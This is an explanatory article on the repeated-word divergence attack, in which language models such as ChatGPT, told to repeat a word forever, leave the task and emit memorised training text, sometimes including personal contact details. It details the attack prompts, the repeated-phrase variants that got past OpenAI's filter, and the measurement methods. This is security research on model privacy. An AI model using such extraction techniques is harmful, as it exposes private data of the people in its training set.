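# Why language models asked to repeat a word leave the task and emit stored text

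## What happens when a language model is asked to repeat one word forever?

A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text one small piece at a time. When a user asks it to repeat a single word forever, it often complies for a few hundred repetitions, then drops the word and writes about something else. Occasionally the new text is a word-for-word passage from the training documents. Researchers have studied this behaviour since 2023, partly because a copied passage may be private or under copyright, and partly because it is odd for a model to fail at such a simple task.

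The best-known case involved OpenAI's ChatGPT running on the model gpt-3.5-turbo. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) told it to repeat the word "poem" forever, and wrote the word fifty times in the request. ChatGPT printed "poem" several hundred times, then switched to text unrelated to the task without further input from the user. In the published transcript, this text included a real person's contact details.

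Most of this output was nonsense, but across many such requests the researchers found more than ten thousand passages that exactly matched existing documents. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation covering the same experiments, ChatGPT almost always left its chatbot persona and produced output that resembled raw text from the internet, but this output only sometimes contained anything memorised.

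### Three outcomes

A test like this can end in three ways. The model may repeat the word until it reaches the limit on the length of its answer. It may leave the task and write unremarkable text. Or it may leave the task and write stored text, which matches the training data word for word. By convention, the match must be at least 50 tokens long, or about 38 English words, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

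When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat words made up of several tokens, it either kept repeating them or replied that following the request would not be productive. Departures into ordinary text are easiest to see in LLaMA-1, which Meta released in 2023. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample in which LLaMA-1 follows a run of "poem" with the remark that the 19th century was a time of great change in the United States, then gets stuck on a few sentences about industrialisation and social change. In another sample, it moves from "poem" to "poetry" to "rhymes", then repeats "rhyming" over and over. The passages that ChatGPT copied in 2023 are the standard example of stored text.

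Leaving the task is usually called divergence. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the 2023 paper, defines an output as divergent if the model first performs a repetitive task correctly, then departs from it and goes on writing. A model has not diverged if it refuses at the outset, because it never performed the task, or if it prints the word 400 times and stops, because it does not go on writing. The definition covers any text the model writes after leaving the task, so a divergent output need not contain stored text. All twelve open models that Nasr and colleagues tested diverged, but almost never into stored text.

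Whether a model's output counts as stored text depends on the test a researcher applies. Yona and colleagues fed a repeated word to Pythia-12b, a model whose training data is public, and got a short explanation of 3D printing that rephrases a web page in that data. They present it as an example of leakage, but it does not count under the 50-token convention because the wording differs. The convention misses close paraphrase, so counts based on it are lower bounds.

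### How a model chooses its next word

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) defines a token as the smallest unit of text on which a language model operates, such as a word, part of a word, or a character. For ChatGPT, common short words such as "poem" and "company" are single tokens, while longer or rarer words are split into several.

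At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy choice always picks the most probable token. Random sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is picked one time in five on average.

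Greedy choice and random sampling give very different results when a model repeats a word. Suppose that "poem" has probability 0.999 at every step. Greedy choice prints "poem" for as long as the program runs. Under random sampling, the chance of 500 copies in a row is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. If the probability per step is 0.99, the chance falls below 1 per cent. In real models the probability shifts as the run gets longer, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small chances of producing another word add up.

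The model takes in everything it has written so far, so repetition in its output soon becomes repetition in its input. Researchers have studied the two separately. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), a study of how repetitive prompts change a model's predictions, notes that most earlier work concerned the output, especially the loops that models fall into under greedy decoding. The "poem" exchange involves both kinds of repetition. The request already contained fifty copies of the word, and after the model had written a few hundred more, its input was almost entirely that word.

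Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

- with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits;
- with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, it is 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens.

While the model keeps repeating the word, one token has most of the probability at each step, so the entropy of the next-token distribution is low. In ordinary prose, the entropy is low in the middle of a fixed phrase and higher where a new sentence begins.

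People sometimes call a model's repetition "mode collapse", but the term has two senses. It can mean a loss of variety across many answers, as when a user asks for a joke in a hundred separate conversations and gets the same three jokes. It can also mean that one answer shrinks to a single token or phrase. The forum post *Artefacts generated by mode collapse in GPT-4 Turbo* uses it for events within one answer, such as a string of "a a a a" or a long run of synonyms for shouting and weeping. A model may show either without the other, since a hundred identical jokes can each be fluent. The "poem" exchange involves repetition within one answer, and "repetition loop" is a less ambiguous name for that.

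### Base models and chat models

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Then they tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and usually on human ratings of its answers. The result is a chat model, which follows requests and writes like an assistant.

The software also changes what the model receives. Nasr and colleagues explain that a chat product places the user's message inside a template that begins with a general instruction and labels each speaker, and the model writes what follows the assistant's label. A user therefore cannot just give a chat model half a sentence to finish. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue the opening of a text about the BBC that they later showed the model had memorised. It apologised that the information was incomplete. A base model would most likely have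 continued the sentence.

When a chat model switches from repeating "poem" to producing web text, it stops both repeating the word and acting as an assistant. A base model has no assistant role to abandon, so it only stops repeating. Any explanation of the ChatGPT case has to cover both changes, but evidence from base models bears directly only on why the repetition stops.

### Inside the model

These models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer then updates. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. The last token's hidden state at the final layer determines the next-token distribution. If this hidden state is nearly the same for two texts, the model will make nearly the same prediction for both, even if the texts look very different.

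Information moves between tokens through attention, which is a weighted average. From the hidden state of token $i$ the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to that point, turns the resulting scores into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i^{\top} k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

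where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The function that converts scores into weights is the softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and always add up to 1. No token can therefore drop out of the average entirely, and a token with a low score can still matter if there are enough copies of it. A layer runs many such averages in parallel, called attention heads, and then passes each token's vector through a further block of artificial neurons that handles every position separately.

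The sums above run only over positions up to $i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, means that the computation for a token can use only that token and earlier ones. The average for the first token of a text therefore has only one term, the token itself, with a weight of 1.

In most models, that first token is a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker that the software puts at the start of the text. Later tokens tend to give it a very large share of their attention, whatever the text is about. OpenAI's models have a related marker for the end of a text. During training, developers join many documents into one long sequence and put a marker of this kind between them, so a model is trained many times to disregard one document and begin another.

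### Discovery and patch

Users had seen the effect before anyone studied it. In May 2023 a Reddit user asked ChatGPT to respond with only the letter A, as many times as it could. After a long run of As, it produced what looked like sales copy from a French bulldog breeder's website. BGR's *This bizarre trick broke ChatGPT’s computer brain* (2023) describes the episode as a malfunction. The website Futurism then got similarly strange results with other letters, including guitar chords and song lyrics after the letter D. When Chris Smith, who wrote the BGR article, tried Z, A, H and P, ChatGPT kept repeating the letter. He thought that results might vary from user to user, or that OpenAI had already fixed the problem. Given what came later that summer, variation is the likelier explanation.

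Milad Nasr discovered the behaviour by accident on 11 July, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post that accompanied the 2023 paper. He was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt told it to say "poem poem poem". The team did not understand what they had found until 31 July, when a first analysis showed that long sequences from ChatGPT's output also appeared in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that several other people found the same trick independently in early August, but also did not realise that the model was reproducing training data.

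The model's departure from the task was in public view by May at the latest, but the output looked like nonsense. Someone had to compare it with a large body of documents to recognise that some of it was stored text.

The team sent a draft to OpenAI on 30 August, allowed the customary 90 days for security flaws, and published on 28 November 2023. By then their original request no longer worked. When a 404 Media reporter tried to repeat the experiment for *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused. Soon afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*, ChatGPT began to flag such requests as breaches of its rules.

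The patch did not immediately cover every way of accessing the model. Around the time of publication, a reporter for The Decoder tried GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud service and still got a long repetition followed by random text, though he could not establish whether any of it came from the training data (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). This suggests that OpenAI blocked the request in its own product rather than changing the model, but one trial is not enough to be sure. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this particular attack no longer worked but that the general problem of divergence remained. The ChatGPT results come from a 2023 model that has since been replaced, but researchers still study the behaviour behind them.

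Four steps lead from the request to a copied passage, and each needs an explanation of its own:

1. Why does the repetition hold for hundreds of tokens once it has begun?
2. Why does it then break, when everything in the text so far points to one more copy of the word?
3. Why does the model go on as if a new text were starting, when it could apologise or return to the task?
4. Why is the new text sometimes a stored passage, and in most models almost never?

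## How do we know that ChatGPT's stray text came from its training data?

OpenAI kept the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo secret, so nobody outside the company could check whether it contained a given passage. A language model can also invent a biography, a legal notice or a telephone number that looks as real as a copied one, so Nasr and colleagues needed evidence that ruled out invention.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) treats proof of training as a statistical test. To prove that a company trained a model on one of its articles, a newspaper has to show that the model behaves in a way that would be very unlikely if the company had left the article out. A common approach, called membership inference, measures how well the model predicts the article, on the theory that models are better at predicting text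 they were trained on. Measuring how often this method gives a false positive would require retraining the same model many times without the article, which no outsider can do with a commercial model. A model may also predict the article well without having been trained on it, for instance because dozens of other websites quote and discuss it.

Zhang and colleagues make an exception for long passages that a model reproduces word for word. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts that someone tries, and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of outputs that could plausibly follow them. If a model that never saw the passage would find all these outputs about equally likely, then

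$$\text{chance of a false alarm} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}.$$

Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence that a model memorized its training data, because the prompt has only one likely continuation. Neither is repeating a string from the prompt. But a request to repeat the word "poem" gives no hint of a website's terms of service, so a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance. Even if the model had only two plausible choices at each of 50 tokens, there would be $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible outputs. The probability of producing one particular passage in a million attempts would be about one in a billion.

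This bound applies to a single passage chosen in advance. Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with every passage in a huge collection, which makes accidental matches far more likely. They therefore had to measure how long such matches get.

### Nine terabytes of comparison text

In 2021, Carlini and others recovered about 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose training data is also unpublished, by searching Google for its output and reading the results. That method doesn't work for millions of tokens.

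Nasr and colleagues automated the check. They could not get OpenAI's training data, but they could get text that probably overlapped with it, because most developers draw on the same public web. They merged four of the largest published training collections:

- The Pile (400 gigabytes), a mixture that includes Wikipedia, computer code and web pages;
- RefinedWeb (1,080 gigabytes), mostly general web text;
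- RedPajama (2,240 gigabytes), an attempt to reproduce the data behind Meta's LLaMA;
- Dolma (5,600 gigabytes), mostly web text, with code and scientific papers.

The total is about nine terabytes without duplicate documents. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, this text was on the internet before ChatGPT existed. The timing matters because people also post ChatGPT's answers online, and a match with one of those pages would not show that the text came from the training data.

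Reading nine terabytes for every query would take too long, so the team built a suffix array, an index that finds exact strings quickly. A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string that occurs in a text is the beginning of one of its suffixes. For example, "nan" occurs in "banana" because the suffix "nana" begins with it. To find "nan", a program goes to the middle of the sorted list, checks whether "nan" belongs before or after that point, discards the other half, and repeats with the remaining half. The index stores only the starting position of each suffix, so the list for "banana" is stored as 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, counting from zero.

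Each step halves the list, so searching even nine trillion characters takes only about 43 steps. But the index took up 45 terabytes, and the team had to split it into 32 parts and load them into memory one at a time. Building the index and running all the searches in the 2023 paper took three weeks on one large cloud computer.

### When is a match long enough?

Short matches are weak evidence, since anyone who writes English will reuse phrases that already exist online. Nasr and colleagues measured how long such accidental matches get by comparing RedPajama with news articles written after the largest training collections were created. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens. The researchers doubled this to be safe and set the threshold at 50 tokens.

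They concede that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". A lower threshold yields more matches, but the comparisons between models came out the same way at 40 and 100 tokens.

A much lower threshold would have made the matches weaker evidence of memorisation. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched a similar collection for matches of at least 50 characters, whereas 50 tokens would be roughly 150 to 200 characters. They found a mixture of rare memorised strings and stock phrases. They then ran the same search on human writing, such as explanations and short stories posted on Reddit. The typical human text had no match of 50 characters, and the very long matches that did occur, in film reviews, were due to plagiarism. This supports the assumption that long exact matches seldom happen by accident.

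Nasr and colleagues required the matching text to be long and to have high entropy, which here means that its tokens must be varied and hard to predict from one another. Length alone is not enough because fifty spaces in a row, or the numbers from 1 to 50, will match something in any large collection, whoever writes them.

A more serious objection is that a model might produce an exact passage it never trained on. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this with models small enough to train twice. They found 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40 per cent of the sequences.

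Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates of every surviving sequence they traced. The deletion had missed these copies because a few characters differed. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1 per cent of the targets survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing an original passage that happened to match a target.

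A long match therefore shows that the model trained on the passage or something very close to it, but not which web page the text came from. The evidence that ChatGPT's text came from its training data is stronger than this experiment suggests, because Liu and colleagues gave their models half of each sequence, while ChatGPT received only a repeated word.

### Extractable and discoverable memorisation

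Researchers test for stored text in two ways, and the results can differ widely. Write $\text{Gen}(p)$ for the text that a model produces from a prompt $p$. Nasr and colleagues use these definitions:

- A training passage $x$ is *extractably memorised* if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt $p$ such that $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.
- A training passage $x$ is *discoverably memorised* if the model produces $x$ when given the text that comes immediately before it in the training data. If the training data contains $p$ followed by $x$, then $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.

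Extractable memorisation is the training data that an outsider could obtain from a model. Discoverable memorisation is easier to measure, but only for someone who already has the training documents, because it tests whether the model can complete them. Earlier studies had found that many models could complete roughly 1 per cent of their training data, while real attempts at extraction had recovered far less.

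Nasr and colleagues compared extraction with discoverable memorisation on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. Even after generating several hundred billion tokens, they had extracted just over a third of the discoverable passages in their sample. They also extracted some passages that the model had failed to complete when given the true opening. Discoverable memorisation is therefore only an approximate upper limit on what can be extracted, though researchers often treat it as a strict one.

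The "poem" request is a test of extraction, since it contains no training text.

### How much did ChatGPT copy?

Before they tried repeated words, Nasr and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo ordinary prompts. They asked it to copy random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and continue the text. ChatGPT typically copied the snippet and then offered to help. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, 0.02 per cent were in passages of at least 50 tokens that matched text in the nine-terabyte collection.

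Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but was not trained for conversation. It continues the text it receives, and 0.85 per cent of its output was copied. OpenAI has not disclosed how similar the two models are, but the researchers presume they are about the same size.

When told to repeat a word, gpt-3.5-turbo emitted copied text about 150 times as often as it did under ordinary prompts. The ordinary rate was 0.02 per cent of tokens, so this comes to about 3 per cent.

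| Model and prompt | Share of tokens copied | Copied tokens per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, ordinary prompts | 0.02% | 20 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, ordinary prompts | 0.85% | 850 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, told to repeat a word | about 3% | about 3,000 |

If every copied passage were exactly 50 tokens long, ChatGPT's ordinary output would contain one every 250,000 tokens, about the length of two novels. The non-chat model's output would contain one about every 5,900 tokens, and ChatGPT's output when asked to repeat a word would contain one every 1,700.

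Under ordinary prompts, the non-chat model's rate of copying was about 40 times the chat model's. The rate in the repeated-word output was about 3.5 times the non-chat model's. The first ratio is more reliable. In a smaller run of 1,000 completions per model, which Nasr and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper, ordinary prompts gave 0.08 per cent for the chat model and 2.48 per cent for the non-chat model. That is still about a thirtyfold gap, but the 3 per cent in the repeated-word output is then barely above the non-chat model's rate. It is safe to say that divergence raised ChatGPT from almost no copying to at least the level of its non-chat relative, but the claim that it went well beyond that level depends on the larger run.

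The share of ChatGPT's output that was copied also varied with the details of the request and exceeded 5 per cent in the team's most productive set-up.

### What the copied passages contained

The 2023 version of the paper reported more than 10,000 distinct copied strings, and the 2025 version reported 27,171. Both versions give the cost of the queries as 200 dollars, so the higher number probably comes from a new count of the same output. Over 93 per cent of the strings appeared only once and about 4 per cent appeared twice, so ChatGPT was evidently drawing on a large store of text rather than repeating a few passages.

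The longest string, from a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000 characters, and several hundred strings had more than 1,000. Matches that long are very rare in everyday use. Aerni and colleagues found one in about 0.01 per cent of the answers that a range of 2024 chat models gave to ordinary writing requests.

Much of the material was boilerplate, such as copyright notices, lists of countries and the small print of an investment report. It also included paragraphs from novels, all of Poe's "The Raven", abstracts of research papers, a Python script from a machine-learning tutorial, and sexually explicit text. In some outputs the model merged two stored texts, such as the wording of two common software licences.

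Some of the best evidence is that ChatGPT reproduced an exact bitcoin address and web addresses containing random characters. A model might conceivably write a sentence of legal boilerplate without having seen it in training, but it cannot guess a string that a computer generated at random.

The two versions of the paper give different figures for personal information because they count different things. In 2023 the team searched 15,000 outputs for anything that looked like a name, birthday, address, telephone number or online account, then checked whether it appeared in the nine-terabyte collection. They found matches in 16.9 per cent of all the outputs, and in 85.8 per cent of those with apparent personal information. Unmatched details may have been invented, or may have come from documents outside the collection. The 2025 version counts only telephone numbers and email addresses, which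 an automated tool found in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5 per cent. Nasr and colleagues warn that such tools make mistakes.

### Why the true figure is higher

A passage that matches the collection is almost certainly stored text, but other passages may be too, because OpenAI may have trained on documents that the collection lacks.

Nasr and colleagues checked how much their automatic search was missing by cutting 494 of ChatGPT's outputs into 50-token pieces and looking for each piece on Google by hand. They found 150 of the outputs somewhere on the web, while the automatic search had identified only 70.

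Some of the difference between the manual and automatic searches comes from their standards. The people searching by hand accepted text that matched a web page almost word for word, while the automatic search required exact matches. The difference therefore does not show that the collection contains just half of the relevant documents. A looser standard can greatly increase the number of matches. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), which studied the text that developers use in the later, tuning stages of training, compared passages by meaning. It estimated that even approximate string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of what the models reproduced. That estimate does not carry over to ChatGPT, because the study used a different kind of data and a much broader definition of copying.

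The team also tested how the size of the collection affected the number of matches. A random 200-gigabyte subset would have revealed slightly under 20 per cent of them. From how the count rose as the collection grew, the team estimated that doubling the full nine terabytes would add about another 20 per cent. This assumes that the new text would resemble the old. The source of the text matters as well as its size, since The Pile yielded more matches than RefinedWeb, which is more than twice as large.

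### How much might ChatGPT have stored in total?

The counts depend on how many queries the researchers could afford. To estimate what further queries would find, they used a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of species they have not yet seen. If nearly every animal in a survey belongs to a species that appears only once, many species must remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimator makes this precise. In its simplest form,

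$$P(\text{next copied string is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of strings seen exactly once and $N$ is the total number of copied strings, including repeats. Take 100 distinct strings from ChatGPT, of which 93 appeared once, 4 twice and, say, 3 three times. Then $N = 93 + 8 + 9 = 110$, and the chance that the next one is new is about 85 per cent. The supply was nowhere near running out.

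Nasr and colleagues applied a refined version of this formula repeatedly in a simulation and got a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They call this "an exceptionally poor estimate". On GPT-Neo 6B, the method needed about 500 million copied examples to give a stable estimate, and with fewer examples its estimates were always too low. Their sample from ChatGPT was more than a thousand times smaller than that.

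They therefore made a bolder guess that if new strings from ChatGPT became rarer in the same way as those from GPT-Neo 6B, the total would be hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. These two figures are consistent only if the sequences overlap, so that one long passage counts many times. A gigabyte is roughly 250 million tokens, and a new 50-token sequence can begin at nearly every one.

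The gigabyte figure is thus an extrapolation from a different and probably much smaller model, and it depends on an assumption that the researchers could not test. They recovered several megabytes from ChatGPT, and nobody has extracted a gigabyte from it.

### The prefix test

ChatGPT rarely copies training text under ordinary prompts, either because chat tuning erased most of the stored text or because it left the text in place and made the model less likely to produce it. Nasr and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations because they now had a list of passages that ChatGPT had definitely stored.

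To test for discoverable memorisation, researchers took the 1,000 longest strings that ChatGPT had emitted while repeating words. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each string and checked whether it produced those 50 tokens exactly.

Given the openings of passages it had written out under a different prompt, the chat model completed 3.5 per cent exactly and another 4 per cent with at most five tokens wrong. Given the same openings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75 per cent exactly, and 84 per cent to within five words.

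The chat model had stored the text it failed to complete, since every string on the list came from that model. Testing ChatGPT only by asking it to complete known documents would have suggested that it stored very little. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* recommends that developers also test the base model, because chat tuning can hide almost all of the stored text from standard tests.

The 75 per cent figure also suggests that the models learned these passages during base-model training, since both had stored the same strings even though they were probably tuned differently. Tuning is short by comparison, which may be why it erased so little.

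The 1,000 strings are the longest ones that ChatGPT had already emitted, so they are not a fair sample of everything it had stored. Long strings include much boilerplate that appears on many websites. The 75 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the non-chat model could complete less common text.

The test also doesn't show whether the tuning or the chat template kept the model from producing the text. Later work by Nasr and colleagues shows that this barrier was easy to remove. After a little further training in completing text, the chat model could finish most of the strings of this kind that they had set aside for testing.

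## Do other models leave the task, and do they emit stored text too?

ChatGPT emitted an unusually large amount of stored text, but many other models also leave the task. Researchers have given repeated-word prompts to more than a dozen of them. Most stop repeating the word in a large share of attempts, and very little of what they write afterwards matches their training data.

### Twelve open models

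Nasr and colleagues ran the test on twelve open models, which anyone can download and run. All were base models, and they came from seven families, including Falcon, Mistral, Pythia, and Meta's OPT and LLaMA. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

All twelve models left the task, but at very different rates. OPT 1.3B did so in 32.3 per cent of attempts and Pythia 1.4B in 85.3 per cent. These two models are almost the same size, so size cannot explain the gap. Nasr and colleagues conclude that other factors also matter, but do not identify them.

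The models emitted stored text far less often than they left the task. Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 6.9B did so in less than 0.05 per cent of cases, and LLaMA 65B in less than 0.14 per cent. Pythia 1.4B left the task at least 1,700 times for each time it went on to emit a stored passage.

A low rate could mean only that the researchers lacked the right documents to compare with. That is unlikely for Pythia, because its developers trained it on The Pile, which is part of the nine-terabyte collection. The collection covers LLaMA's training data less fully, because it contains only an outside attempt to reproduce that data.

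These models do contain stored text. Nasr and colleagues gave several of them the same kind of Wikipedia snippets they gave ChatGPT, and collected a billion tokens from each. Stored passages made up 0.45 per cent of the tokens from Pythia 1.4B, 0.55 per cent from Pythia 6.9B, 0.79 per cent from LLaMA 65B and 1.44 per cent from RedPajama 7B, which had the highest share.

For these base models, a repeated word apparently drew out stored text less often than an ordinary prompt. If Pythia 6.9B's answers to the Wikipedia snippets were all about the same length, at least 0.55 per cent of them contained some stored text, more than ten times the rate after a repeated word. For LLaMA 65B, the ratio is at least five. The true ratios may be smaller, because an answer that begins with hundreds of copies of a word has less room for other text.

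ChatGPT did the opposite, copying about 150 times as much text after a repeated word as under ordinary prompts. The difference makes sense if the repeated word mainly undid the effect of chat tuning, which base models have not had.

### GPT-4 and the Dropbox tests

The same request failed to extract stored text from GPT-4, a chat model that OpenAI offered alongside gpt-3.5-turbo. This suggests that extraction takes more than undoing chat tuning. Nasr and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4 kept repeating the word or switched to ordinary text.

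GPT-4 had stored training text. Under ordinary prompts, stored passages made up 0.60 per cent of its tokens, compared with 0.08 per cent for gpt-3.5-turbo in the same run of 1,000 completions. Nasr and colleagues then trained GPT-4 further on 1,000 examples of text completion, through limited research access from OpenAI. The share rose to 4.8 per cent when the examples came from The Pile, and to 11.35 per cent when they were passages that ChatGPT had emitted while repeating words.

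Llama 2 70B shows a similar gap between what a model stores and what it emits. Under ordinary prompts, 4.11 per cent of the base model's tokens were in stored passages, while the chat version produced none in 1,000 completions. After further training, the chat version emitted some stored text again, up to 1.44 per cent.

*Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes what engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox saw on successive OpenAI models. During a security review in April 2023, a month before the Reddit user's run of As, they noticed that long repeated sequences in a prompt could make a model ignore its instructions. By October they had traced the effect to repeated tokens.

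Most of their prompts contained a long repetition but, unlike the "poem" request, did not ask the model to continue it. In one trial, GPT-3.5 ignored a question placed before the repetition and wrote the same short sentence until it reached its length limit. In another, it produced an unrelated passage about the health of dogs. These outputs are not strictly divergent, because the model never performed a repetitive task, but they show that a long repetition can disrupt an answer even when the user supplies the entire repetition.

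After OpenAI began to block prompts that repeated a single token, Dropbox's engineers found that repeated phrases could still make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 emit stored text. In January 2024, GPT-3.5 responded to one such prompt with text from a software manual, and GPT-4 responded to another with a passage from the Book of Genesis. OpenAI confirmed that both were training data extraction and extended its filter.

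Neither case clearly meets the 50-token convention. Breitenbach and Wood list four sentences from the manual, and the longest match is 43 tokens. Together the four total more than 100 tokens, which makes coincidence very unlikely, but the convention requires one unbroken match. The Genesis passage was close but not identical to a 2016 edition of the English Standard Version. GPT-4 did not produce it every time, and asking directly for one of the verses did not yield the same wording.

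When the engineers asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-word phrase forever, it repeated the phrase for more than 10,700 tokens, until the connection timed out after ten minutes. This fits the finding that GPT-4 resisted the original method, although it is a single trial. Breitenbach and Wood report individual cases and no rates, so their work shows what could happen on these models but not how often.

### Three generations of Gemini

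The most comparable measurements are of Google's chat models, because researchers there ran the same test on three generations. They sent 3,750 prompts asking for repetition, 30 for each of 125 single-token characters. Testing many tokens matters because results depend heavily on which one the model is asked to repeat. On ChatGPT, the most productive words led to stored text over 164 times as often as some others.

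Nasr and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in about 1,650 of the 3,750 generations (44 per cent). Training data made up 0.35 per cent of the tokens in those divergent outputs, roughly a ninth of ChatGPT's rate. The copied text came from 23 documents, while ChatGPT had emitted thousands of distinct passages for less than twice the money.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model, often left the task, so leaving the assistant role is evidently not enough to produce copying on ChatGPT's scale. Because Nasr and colleagues give no copying rate for Gemini under ordinary prompts, it is unclear whether the repeated characters increased its copying at all.

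Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) repeats the test on the next two generations of models. The Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite models diverged about 69 per cent of the time, and the Gemini 2.5 models about 59 per cent. When they diverged, the models emitted stored text roughly 0.2 per cent of the time, and much of it was boilerplate code or web content.

It is unclear whether the 0.2 per cent is a share of outputs or of tokens. The method description refers to the number of divergent outputs that match training data, while the result refers to the rate of "text emitted". If it is a share of outputs, and each group of models received 3,750 prompts, only four or five answers in each group contained stored text. If it is a share of tokens, it is directly comparable with the 0.35 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

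On the second reading, the newer models left the task more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro but copied less when they did. This is good evidence that leaving the task and copying have partly separate causes, though it is weaker than a controlled comparison because the models differ in size and training as well as age.

The drop in copying may mean the newer models store less text. Google also tested discoverable memorisation on a sample of over 700,000 training documents, and the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models completed passages much less often than earlier Google models. However, the ChatGPT results show that a completion test can badly underestimate what a chat model has stored.

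When the newer Gemini models did not diverge, they had often refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request. A lower divergence rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is better at repeating.

### Comparing the rates

The table gives the year of each model, but all the measurements were published in 2025. The table also includes one figure from *Retracing the Past* (2025), which tested Llama 2 70B on 500 repetition prompts.

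| Model | Year | Divergence rate | Stored-text rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2022 | 32.3% | no figure given |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2023 | 85.3% | under 0.05% of cases |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2023 | diverged, rate shown only in a chart | under 0.05% of cases |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | diverged, rate shown only in a chart | under 0.14% of cases |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 78% | no overall rate given |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | no figure given | method did not work |
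| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 44% | 0.35% of tokens in divergent outputs |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | 2025 | about 69% | about 0.2% after divergence, unit unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | about 59% | about 0.2% after divergence, unit unclear |

The divergence rates are roughly comparable because each is a share of attempts, but the definitions differ slightly. *Retracing the Past* counts any answer in which the model stops repeating the word, while Nasr and colleagues count only those in which it then keeps writing.

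The stored-text rates are much harder to compare. Suppose that a researcher sends 1,000 prompts, the model leaves the task in 500 of its answers, and it writes 1,000 tokens each time it does. One answer contains a stored passage of 100 tokens. The researcher could report any of these rates:

- 0.1 per cent of all generations;
- 0.2 per cent of divergent outputs;
- 0.02 per cent of the tokens written after the departure.

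The highest of these figures is ten times the lowest, although they describe the same passage. Counting the repeated words as output would reduce the share of tokens further. So the 0.35 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro does not show that it copied more than LLaMA 65B, whose rate is a share of cases.

The measured rate of stored text also depends on how much of the training data the researchers could search. They could search essentially all of it for Pythia but only part of it for ChatGPT. Google could in principle check every output against its own training data, but the Gemini 2.5 report does not specify how much Google searched for the divergence test. Google may also have counted near matches in that test, as it did in its completion test, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted only exact matches.

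### Newer models

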